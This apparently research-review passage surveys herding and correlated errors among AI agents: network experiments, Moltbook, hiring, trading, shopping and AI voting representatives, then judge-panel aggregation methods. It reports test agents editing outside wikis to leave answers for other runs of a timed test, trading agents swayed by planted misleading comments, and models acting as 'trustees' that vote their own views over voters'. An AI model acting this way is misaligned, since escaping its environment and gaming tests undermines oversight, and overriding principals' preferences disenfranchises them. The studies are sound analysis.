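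π_R = (D_R + 1.5 N_R) / (D + 1.5 N)

where D_R is the communication that type R has received, N_R is its number of agents, and D and N are the totals for both types. The rule for senders is the same, but with communication sent. Late in a run, past communication accounts for about four-fifths of this probability.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify the rule on the grounds that agents in a real network can't see everyone. But the rule also builds a form of preferential attachment into the software. The prompts they publish don't tell an agent how many links another agent has, so agents can't directly seek out popular partners, and it is the program that makes prominent agents more prominent.

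A rough calculation from the default settings shows how much the exposure rule can increase the effect of a small preference. Suppose agents slightly prefer one type's pitches, enough to give it 54% of the communication sent if the program showed both types equally. With the exposure rule, its share would eventually settle at about 60%. Four of its ten percentage points above an even split would come from the agents' preference and six from the program. Luck matters less in this design, because a lead shrinks when agents have no preference. A type that had sent 60% of the communication so far would then send only about 56% in the next step.

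Earlier network-formation experiments examined whether language-model agents favour popular partners when they can see who is popular. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) reported that agents formed networks with a few large hubs through preferential attachment. Papachristou and Yuan (2025) also found preferential attachment, along with homophily, the tendency of similar agents to link to each other.

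Agents may also copy others without checking how well those others are doing. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents in a network guessed locations in search of the highest payoff. Language-model agents copied more than both people and agents that used statistical search methods. But the correlation between how much a language-model agent copied and its payoff was 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two of the statistical methods.

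### What prominence does to accuracy

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also froze finished networks and had the agents exchange information for five more rounds on each of 50 questions. Correct answers became more common and false claims less common when the prominent agents were the reliable ones, and the opposite happened when they were unreliable. False claims also spread further from central agents than from agents at the edge of the network.

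They then weakened the advantage by reducing every grant for communication from the favoured role to the other, such as from explainers to verifiers, by a fixed amount. Larger reductions modestly improved accuracy when the favoured agents were less reliable, and gradually lowered it when they were more reliable. Answer quality in debates followed the same pattern.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy conclude that designers should preserve or strengthen the prominence of capable agents. They only tested weakening it, so the benefit of strengthening it is an inference. All the agents in these accuracy tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests can't show what happens when a stronger or weaker model becomes central. Designers must also already know which agents are reliable to follow this advice.

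### A wiki where agents copied what they could see

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their test environment. They used the wikis to leave questions and answers for other runs of the same timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. The record includes the full text of each page after every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct what an agent could have seen before it wrote.

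A page that accounted for a fifth of the wiki's last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents that chose an existing page. Recent edits mattered much more than the number of past authors. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten recent edits as one with a single recent edit. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, having a few past authors roughly doubled a page's chances of being chosen, but having fifty did not increase them further.

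Unlike recency, preferential attachment gives old links as much weight as new ones. Recency can still produce hubs, because each new edit returns a page to the top of the list. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked at random from the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

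The agents' tasks could also explain much of this pattern. Many runs received the same task at about the same time, and an agent with a question about OECD statistics had good reason to write on the OECD page, whatever the list of recent edits showed. The simulation doesn't account for page topics, so its close fit doesn't rule out this explanation.

The agents' wording is better evidence of copying. Some agents called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others "#4", and newcomers mostly used the form already on the page. Newcomers that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time. The model's own habits were harder to displace. Agents that saw only lower-case "confirmed" still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time.

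De Marzo and colleagues also found 348 cases in which the page and the most recent uses across the wiki favoured different forms, and agents followed the page in 72% of them. A habit shared by all the agents can't easily explain this result, because it would tend to produce the same form on every page.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, reply to posts and comments, and vote them up or down. Votes determine a post's score, which the feed can use for ranking, and the approval an agent receives from others adds up to a total called karma. People can read the site, but its interface is designed to let only agents take part.

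The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a user's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), they fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes by default. The checklist has them look at the feed and perhaps write a comment or a post.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October 6, 2026, and collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. Almost 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, soon after the launch, but weekly activity later fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined.

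### How unequal attention is

Three other studies cover shorter periods. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examines the first twelve days, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) maps who replied to whom up to February 2. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected data until March 9. All three studies found that attention was very unequal, but how unequal depends on what they counted and when.

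| Study | Sample | Concentration of attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price and colleagues | 15,083 accounts, 20,040 posts | Top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 authors, 1.3 million posts | Top 1% of agents received 43.5% of upvotes |
| Hou and Ji | 17,417 agents | Top 10% of agents received nearly half of incoming interactions |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 184,909 agents, 4.2 million posts | 0.5% of posts held about 62% of comments |

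The 97% figure needs particular caution because Price and colleagues recorded 886,840 upvotes on a single post, while no post in the later and larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues has more than 7,858. The platform may have corrected its totals between the two collections. Attention in the early data was still more unequal than posting. Even without the top 1% of accounts, the Gini coefficient for upvotes was 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the number of posts written by all authors.

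Spam distorts the comment counts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These made up 0.8% of all posts but contained about half of the stored comments. After excluding these posts, they still found a few posts with very long discussions and many with almost none.

Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. The medians were 21 and 1. Early votes may have attracted more votes, a process called preferential attachment. But early accounts also had more days to collect votes and less competition, and some may have had promotion from the platform or more skilled operators. Price and colleagues list all of these possibilities and don't claim that the pattern proves preferential attachment.

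Posts also differ in ways unrelated to their popularity, such as length. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85% of posts with at least 500 words got a response, compared with 17% of those with ten words or fewer.

### Upvotes grow more slowly than comments

On Moltbook, posts with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes (average upvotes scale as the number of comments to the power 0.79), compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that direct replies to a post grow almost in proportion to its total number of comments on both platforms.

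Downvotes make up only 0.31% of votes, so they don't explain the difference. The pattern also held for posts of every age and for authors with high or low karma.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the weak connection between commenting and voting to the checklist, which prompted agents to comment. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step. That helps explain why 54% of posts and 97% of comments had no upvotes. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia point out that a general reluctance to vote would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in small and large discussions, leaving the exponent at 1. They consider the cause an open question.

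### Who replies to whom

Agents on Moltbook rarely return each other's attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of links between agents were reciprocated, compared with 22% on Twitter and 30% to 60% in other human communities. In 91% of discussions, the author of the post never commented again, and in 86%, no comment received a reply.

It is too early to say whether Moltbook is more or less close-knit than a human network, because the existing results are hard to reconcile. Hou and Ji found that two agents linked to the same third agent were also linked to each other more often than in nearly all the human networks they examined. But when they counted every set of three agents in a sample of 5,000, they found fewer sets with all three linked to each other than in randomly rewired networks with the same number of links per agent.

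In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ranked agents daily to see whether the same ones stayed highly ranked. They used PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that attract more attention themselves. A few agents stood out each day, but they changed from day to day. If popularity accumulated as in the basic preferential-attachment model, early hubs should have kept more of their advantage.

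### Do agents respond to upvotes?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MoltNet* that upvotes encourage agents to post. Their data cover 148,335 agents in Moltbook's first month. For each of about 45,000 agents with positive karma, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60% for agents with the most karma and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking.

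These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an agent has three posts and each is equally likely to be the most upvoted, on average 33% of its posts will come after the most upvoted one. For an agent with many posts, the expected share is close to 50%. Much of the gap between 35% and 60% may therefore exist because high-karma agents posted more often. If posts also tended to get more votes in the site's early days, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to be an early one, with more posts after it, even if the agent ignored votes.

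Feng and colleagues found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their personas after their most upvoted post. But agents' activity was drifting from their personas over time anyway. More than half of all posts in the dataset were formulaic messages for creating a digital token, and most of them appeared on one day in February. An agent that posted these messages would have seemed to abandon its persona, regardless of the votes it had received.

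Li, Li and Zhou found no sign that votes changed what agents wrote about. They compared each agent's next group of posts with the highest- and lowest-scoring posts in its previous group. The later posts were no closer to the high-scoring ones than when the researchers shuffled the scores. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more similar to it, compared with random posts from the same day.

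Li and colleagues describe this as interaction without influence, but they tested only the content of an agent's own posts. Upvotes could still affect which posts agents read, answer or vote for, which is the kind of influence that would cause herding. Feng and colleagues found that hostile comments were more common under hostile posts, at 13.7% compared with 3.6% elsewhere, though a divisive topic could have provoked both the posts and the comments.

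De Marzo, Marin and Garcia don't have enough evidence to attribute Moltbook's patterns to agents following majorities and preferring popular content, because they don't test either explanation on Moltbook. The wiki study they cite found that agents preferred recently edited pages, not those that had accumulated the most authors.

An experiment on Moltbook could settle part of this disagreement. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a similar one with people in 2013, adding upvotes at random, and found that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Hashemi and colleagues controlled what agents saw in the song experiment, but none of these Moltbook studies did.

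### Similar agents or influenced agents?

Hashemi and Macy analysed about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, and reported both homophily (agents connecting with others already like them) and social influence (agents becoming more alike after they connect). The two are hard to separate because either can result in connected agents that write alike, so even clear similarity between connected agents would not prove influence.

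In 2011, Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that observational data on people generally can't separate homophily from influence if an unmeasured trait affects both whom they connect with and how they behave. For AI agents, the base model could be such a trait. OpenClaw can run different models, and the Moltbook datasets mostly don't record which one an agent used, so researchers usually can't check whether agents that praise the same post share a model.

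Knowing the order of events only partly helps researchers distinguish herding from correlated judgment. If one agent upvotes a post and a second does so an hour later, the second may have seen the first vote, or both may have reached the same judgment separately. Moltbook publishes vote totals but not who voted, so researchers can't follow individual voters.

Shared instructions are another source of similarity. Many Moltbook agents fetch the same checklist, so changing it can alter their behaviour all at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found immediate shifts in activity after the platform changed its posting limits and content filters. An observer who didn't know about those changes might have mistaken the shifts for a trend spreading from agent to agent.

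### Who controls the accounts

People also influence what happens on Moltbook. They write the agents' initial instructions, and the site could not reliably verify that an agent was acting on its own. According to an investigation by the security company Wiz, about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered early in 2026, an average of 88 each. One person with many accounts can make a post look popular without any agent copying another.

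Some accounts probably didn't use a language model for each action. The most active account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which suggests that a script sent them in batches. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), an analysis of posting times cited by Feng and colleagues, found that people had started many of the site's viral phenomena.

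## Models and simulations: hiring, investing and voting

Moltbook's agents mostly decide which posts to answer. More is at stake when agents choose job applicants, trade shares or vote on people's behalf. Researchers have few records of agents doing these things at scale, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations.

### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan model a hiring market in which two firms, each with one job to fill, choose from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make their mistakes independently. A firm chosen at random hires the top applicant in its ranking, and the other firm then hires the highest remaining applicant in its own.

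Suppose the applicants are Ana, Ben and Cara, who are worth 10, 4 and 3 to any employer. The only possible mistake in a ranking is to put Ana last. A human evaluator makes this mistake 30% of the time and the algorithm 15%.

If the firms use separate evaluators, Ana goes unhired only when both overlook her, which happens 9% of the time. If both use the algorithm, a single mistake by it leaves her unhired, which happens 15% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

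| This firm uses | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own evaluator | 6.69 | 6.39 |
| The algorithm | 7.29 | 6.48 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They then average 6.48, less than the 6.69 they had with their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

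The trap exists only if the algorithm overlooks Ana between 9% and about 16.5% of the time. Below that range, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm. Above it, a firm whose competitor used the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluator.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top applicant is still better on average than its second. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The theorem does not show that the trap is common.

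### What applicants gain and lose

The applicants in this model accept any offer. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that the effects differ if applicants can choose between offers. According to a summary by Kim and colleagues, whose team included Peng and Garg, firms that share an algorithm make offers to the same people, who can then choose the job they like best. Firms still fill about as many jobs, so applicants can gain on average.

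A rough calculation shows how large this gain could be. Suppose 30 firms have one job each, and 60 applicants each rank the firms in a random order. If all the firms share one ranking of applicants, the top applicant takes their favourite job, the next takes their favourite of the remaining 29, and so on. The 30 people who find work get about their third choice on average. If each firm instead ranks applicants in its own random order, the people who find work get about their fourteenth choice on average.

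This gain depends on applicants wanting different jobs. If they all agreed on which jobs were best, the average would be the same under both systems. The average also leaves out the 30 people who find no work. When firms share a ranking, the same people are likely to miss out again in the next round of hiring.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas with the 60 real résumés they had used to measure how models' errors correlate. They first looked at systemic exclusion, in which every firm in a market rejects the same applicant. All the firms had the same job description, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest.

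If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of applicants and chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the rate expected from five or six independent firms. The rate was somewhat higher when all the firms used recent models, or models from one company. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

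However, 0.3% is a poor target because firms can reach it only by choosing at random. Twenty firms with perfect judgment and the same job description would also interview the same people and exclude the other 75%. The exclusion rate therefore doesn't measure how many excluded applicants deserved an interview. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if a résumé fits the job badly.

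They then simulated full markets in which each firm hired one person and applicants chose between offers. As Peng and Garg had predicted, applicants who found work were most likely to get a job they preferred when all firms used the same model, and least likely when firms ranked applicants at random. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find work as those who sent one when firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

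The results for firms agree only partly with Kleinberg and Raghavan. Of the markets that used language models, those with a single randomly chosen model were the worst at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. This supports the idea that independent rankings are better than a shared one of equal accuracy. But firms did best with the latest models, even though these were more alike than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more than diversity here. The simulation didn't test the trap itself, which would require comparing a shared model with less accurate but independent evaluators. The human ratings covered only 30 applicants and 15 jobs.

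### Traders who read the same news

Unlike the firms in these hiring models, traders also move the price that others see. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* examines this effect using language-model agents.

The researchers first had seven models decide how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, they found that the models' remaining behaviour was correlated, more strongly for pairs of more capable models. Sharing a developer made no detectable difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence for the link with capability is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

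This correlation limits how far averaging can reduce the group's joint error. The remaining behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over an unlimited number of such models would reduce this only to about 0.010.

The researchers then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. All the language-model agents in a run used the same model, and the other traders bought and sold at random. As language-model agents replaced random traders, the price tracked the true value more closely. The agents could see a good estimate of the true value, so acting alike helped.

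That changed when every agent also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language-model agents trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline level. Orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. This is a severe test, because the comments told agents to trade on the lower figure. It shows how shared information can make similar behaviour dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much a mix of models would help.

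### A simulation of automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses the floor from that trading experiment in a much larger simulation. Each client has an agent that forms views on 20 large American stocks, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The agents follow programmed rules and don't run on language models. Kohli calibrated the simulation with real stock returns from 1990 to 2022 and the market shares of AI providers, but did not observe how real AI advisers behave.

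For a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent investors is

n_eff = 1 / ((1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H))

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's circumstances. Kohli sets it at 0.4. The correlation between models from different providers, ρ, is 0.48, taken from the trading experiment. H measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66.

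The result is 2.0 effective investors, whether the agents serve a thousand clients or ten million. Dividing the clients among a very large number of equally large providers would raise it only to 3.5. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor. It exists because models from different providers still share part of their views.

Kohli found that market-wide falls did not become more severe when more clients used the same provider. The measure was the fall, caused by the agents themselves, that was exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. It grew with the share of the market that agents managed, from 0.62% of the market's value at a 1% share to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. When agents acted strongly on their views, the fall was smaller with one provider (1.44%) than with fully independent views (2.05%).

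Kohli's explanation is that agents mostly act on their views by moving money from one stock to another. If many agents prefer the same stock, they buy it but sell others to pay for it, so the market as a whole changes little. Widespread selling came mainly from automatic risk rules. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when markets became volatile, and 30% halved them after a loss of 15%. These agents tended to sell at the same time even when their views differed.

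The table shows how several measures changed the severe fall when agents managed 5% of the market. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change in the severe fall |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Capping agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
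| Giving agents different risk-rule settings | −52% (±6) |
| Slower trades, a cap and different settings | −63% (±4) |

The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked best for risk rules that react to volatility, and slower trading worked best for those that react to losses.

The evidence that relying on few models causes crowding into individual stocks is weaker than Kohli suggests. Crowding increased when agents acted more strongly on their views. But spreading clients across more providers reduced crowding by only 1% (±3) in the normal case and 5% (±3) when agents acted strongly. More personal advice reduced it more, by 10% to 15%. This fits the monoculture floor, since spreading clients across providers does not remove the correlation between those providers.

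Having more providers protects the market against one provider's errors but not against errors they all share. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers made the same mistake, the fall was about 1.2% in both markets.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the simulated index fell by 39.7%, and the agents deepened that fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the combined measures in place. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the lowest point slightly less severe because they sold early and bought back before the end.

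These figures depend heavily on the rules Kohli chose. The simulation leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' selling, who could soften a fall by buying at low prices or worsen it by selling first. Language-model agents may also change their minds about the whole market more often than the simulated agents do, in which case shared views would cause more joint selling than Kohli found.

### Shopping agents

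Shoppers can crowd into the same product, as investors can crowd into the same stock. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tests this with a simulated online store in which an agent sees a set of products and buys one. The products' market shares varied widely depending on which model did the buying.

The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI agents can concentrate demand on a few products and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. Both findings come from Allouah and colleagues, who also built the simulated store, so they don't independently support its results.

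Suppose 80% of shopping agents run on one model, which picks a certain kettle 60% of the time. If an update lowers that to 20%, the kettle's share of all agents' purchases falls by 32 percentage points, although nothing about the kettle or its buyers has changed. A wider mix of models would reduce the effect of a single update. It would probably also spread purchases over more products, because the product picked most often differed between the models tested.

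Whether concentrated demand harms shoppers is less clear, because the most popular kettle may be the best one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents could also increase competition by searching more easily than people do, and that systematic distortions in what they buy could leave consumers better off overall. The experiments with simulated stores measure what agents choose, but not how satisfied real customers would be.

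### Agents that vote for people

An AI representative is an agent that votes on behalf of a particular person, usually by predicting how that person would vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes such agents for people who own shares through investment funds. Fund managers normally cast the votes for these shares. Some now let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot at Vanguard.

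Fulay and colleagues propose a system in which a fund's investors would describe their values and answer questions about policies, and a language model would estimate the probability that each investor supports a given motion. The fund would weight these probabilities by the size of each investment and add them up. The proposal is a research plan, and they have not yet tested the system.

They leave open whether the fund should round each probability to a yes or no before adding. This choice could matter a great deal if all the representatives share a model. Suppose the model gives each of a thousand investors with equal stakes a 55% chance of supporting a motion. Adding the probabilities gives 55% support, but rounding them first gives 100%.

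*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested whether models can predict people's preferences, using data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on data from half of the participants, then had them predict the other participants' choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time.

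These "digital twins" were more useful for estimating the group's preferences. A random 5% of participants gave a poor estimate of each policy's popularity among all 267, with an R² of about 30% (100% would be a perfect match). Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%, so some individual errors cancelled out or did little harm. But a majority vote among the six models did no better than the models separately, which suggests that they made many of the same mistakes. The models, all old by current standards, also predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated participants more accurately than those of other participants.

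### Predicting a city's budget vote

*Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared models' votes with those of real voters in three US presidential elections and in participatory budgeting in the Swiss city of Aarau. Participatory budgeting, in which residents choose which local projects a city should fund, is a harder kind of vote. The researchers gave the models profiles of the real voters.

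By the researchers' measure, the models matched individual voters 82.3% of the time in the American elections, which had two options, but only 5.2% of the time in the actual Aarau vote. The list of projects funded by the models' votes was much closer to the real one, though how close depended on the counting rule. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Proportional rules, such as the method of equal shares, in effect give every voter an equal part of the budget, so smaller groups can also win projects. Agreement averaged 68.8% under two proportional rules, which was 30.7% higher than under the usual one. Part of this advantage arose because proportional rules fund more projects, but most of it remained when the researchers equalised the number of winners.

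The published version, *Generative AI voting* (2026), covers 363 elections and more than 50,000 simulated voters. It also concludes that proportional rules protect the outcome from models' errors, and suggests that AI representatives could stand in for people who are likely to abstain. In the earlier version, AI representatives restored more of the real outcome when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced random voters.

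This is good evidence that a counting rule can reduce the effect of individual errors, but not that the errors are independent. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, tended to choose from a small set of projects, so its simulated voters agreed too much.

A model may sometimes even choose the rule for combining people's preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three recent models the ratings of two users who had to agree on one option. One common rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and another picks the option that the less satisfied user likes best. When these rules picked different options and the users had not said which rule to use, the models still recommended a single option in at least 93% of cases. The models differed in which rule's option they favoured. If many groups relied on one model, it could settle the same kind of conflict in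 the same way for all of them.

### Do prediction errors cancel?

If AI representatives share a model, their mistakes may all favour the same side, like correlated votes on a jury.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how real survey respondents voted in three American presidential elections, based on their race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Claude was wrong about 15.2% of the 5,141 respondents in 2020.

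If all of these mistakes had favoured one candidate, the predicted vote share would have been off by about 15 percentage points. If each mistake had been independent and equally likely to favour either candidate, the error would typically have been about half a point. The actual error was 3.1 points, about six times that. Most of the mistakes cancelled out, but the remaining error was large enough to make the predicted winner wrong in a close election.

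The errors within some groups were much larger. Claude underestimated Democratic support among men by 10.6 points and overestimated it among women by 3.5. In all three elections, its estimate of the gap between men and women was about three times the real one. The errors for men and women partly offset each other only because the electorate contains both, and they would offset each other much less in an organisation whose members are mostly men.

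Llama's errors also went in the same direction. In every election, both models underestimated Democratic support among men and among voters with at most a high school education. Both overestimated Democratic support among Native American respondents in 2020 by about 14 points, though there were only 89 of them. Mixing the two models would not remove errors like these. Llama also leaned toward the Republican candidate overall in 2012, by 8.3 points.

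Asking the same model repeatedly didn't help either, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Qi and colleagues traced part of the problem to stereotypes. When a profile contained only a person's gender, Claude assigned all men to one candidate and all women to the other. Removing gender from the full profiles reduced its largest gender error by 42% without making it significantly less accurate about individuals.

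### When a representative uses its own judgment

In these studies, models predict what people would choose. A model representing them could instead vote for what it judges best for them. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a delegate and one who uses their own judgment a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using four models and 100 invented American voters.

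As a delegate, a model predicted each voter's choice. As a trustee, it estimated how a policy would affect the voter in the short and long term. The researchers also asked each model for its own view. On policies without expert consensus, GPT-4o's votes as a delegate matched its own view 63% of the time. When it acted as a trustee and gave most weight to the long term, agreement rose to 83%. For the other three models, agreement rose by 11 to 15 percentage points.

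On some issues, nearly all the differences between voters disappeared. On universal healthcare, GPT-4o's votes matched its own position for 65% of the voters when it acted as a delegate and for all of them when it acted as a trustee. The shift was largest for voters described as Republicans. Votes cast for them agreed with the models' own views 19% of the time when the models acted as delegates and 62% of the time when they acted as trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell from 92% to 86%.

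Acting as a trustee also moved most models' votes closer to expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and climate change, so the models' influence was not always harmful. Because the voters were invented, the experiment can't show whether real people would accept these decisions. But it suggests a risk for the shareholder proposal, under which representatives would eventually vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge. A model would have to judge what each investor would conclude, and if it relied on its own opinions, it could cast the same vote for investors who disagree.

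## Tests of remedies

If a fund relies on AI representatives, keeping their votes secret from one another would not correct a stereotype they all share. Reducing shared error requires agents that make mistakes on different questions, or a way to give less weight to votes that repeat each other. Reducing herding requires changing what agents see and when they see it. Referring doubtful cases to people can help with both problems.

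### Choosing judges by how their errors correlate

The formula for the effective number of votes gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 2.5 independent votes for three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. That is more than the 2.2 votes from Kohli's nine judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and it costs roughly a third as much.

Finding three such judges is harder. Even the least correlated pair in Kohli's panel had a correlation of 0.16. Knowing which developer made each judge is a poor guide to how correlated they are. On RewardBench, pairs from the same developer had a correlation 0.11 higher than other pairs, but on MNLI the difference was only 0.05. Anyone assembling a panel therefore has to measure correlations on the kind of question the panel will judge, using questions with known answers. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

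Kohli also removed one judge at a time. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the panel scored 1.3 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). Six of the nine removals raised accuracy. Removing Gemini made the largest difference of the nine, so part of that gain is probably due to chance.

Replacing a judge with a less correlated one can lower a panel's accuracy if the new judge is weak. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time, share a single verdict on 39% of questions, and err independently on the rest. They are worth 1.7 independent votes, and their majority is right 94.4% of the time. If one is replaced by a judge that errs independently but is right only 70% of the time, the panel is worth 2.4 votes, but its majority is right only 92.2% of the time. Li and colleagues did improve panels by swapping in less accurate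 judges, but by at most 1.1 points. Developers should therefore check the accuracy of the whole panel, preferably on questions not used to select it.

### Modelling what the judges share

Another approach keeps the judges and changes how software combines their scores. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each score as a mixture of the answer's true quality, hidden influences on several judges at once (such as a liking for long answers), and the judge's own noise. CARE needs no answer key. It starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows which judges still move together when the others are held constant, and splits it into two parts:

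Θ = S − L

S is mostly zeros and captures direct links between particular judges. L captures a few hidden factors that affect the whole panel. For numerical scores, CARE treats the strongest factor in L as quality and gives more weight to judges whose scores follow it closely. A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It uses how the groups' scores vary together to estimate how judges score good and bad answers with and without the hidden influence.

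CARE's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If they shared a stronger preference for length, CARE would reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the results against a small set of human ratings when this is a concern.

The tests of CARE used 12 datasets and 11 to 20 small models as judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE's error averaged about 18% lower than a majority vote's and 15% lower than a simple average's. Its largest gain, an error 26.8% lower than the majority vote's, came from a dataset where the simple average already did much better than the vote. CARE beat that average by 9%. On the six datasets with yes-or-no verdicts or preferences, the second version of CARE beat the majority vote every time, by 3 to 21 percentage points, but the first version did worse than the vote on three of them.

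These gains are much larger than those in the nine-judge study, where the best stable method recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from a hypothetical independent panel, or only about 7% fewer errors. Kohli did not test CARE but argues that it would face the same limit. This is true for the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, because no weighting can recover an answer that no judge gave. On other items, CARE might do better than the methods Kohli tried. But its gains may also depend on small judges with obvious quirks, and on numerical scores, which carry more information than one-word verdicts. Running CARE on Kohli's panel would help show whether its gains carry over.

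CARE reduces shared biases without removing them. When Zhao and colleagues tested answers altered with superficial emojis or formatting, the judges' average score changed by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, while CARE's changed by 0.38.

Duplicate agents are more dangerous when a method combines their probabilities instead of their votes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three copies of one agent each give the first an 80% chance of being right. Multiplying their probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues propose, gives 98.5%, although the answer is still only 80% likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using a few agents whose knowledge is as independent as possible. They report that performance changes gradually, without collapsing, as agents become more dependent.

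### Counting near-duplicates once

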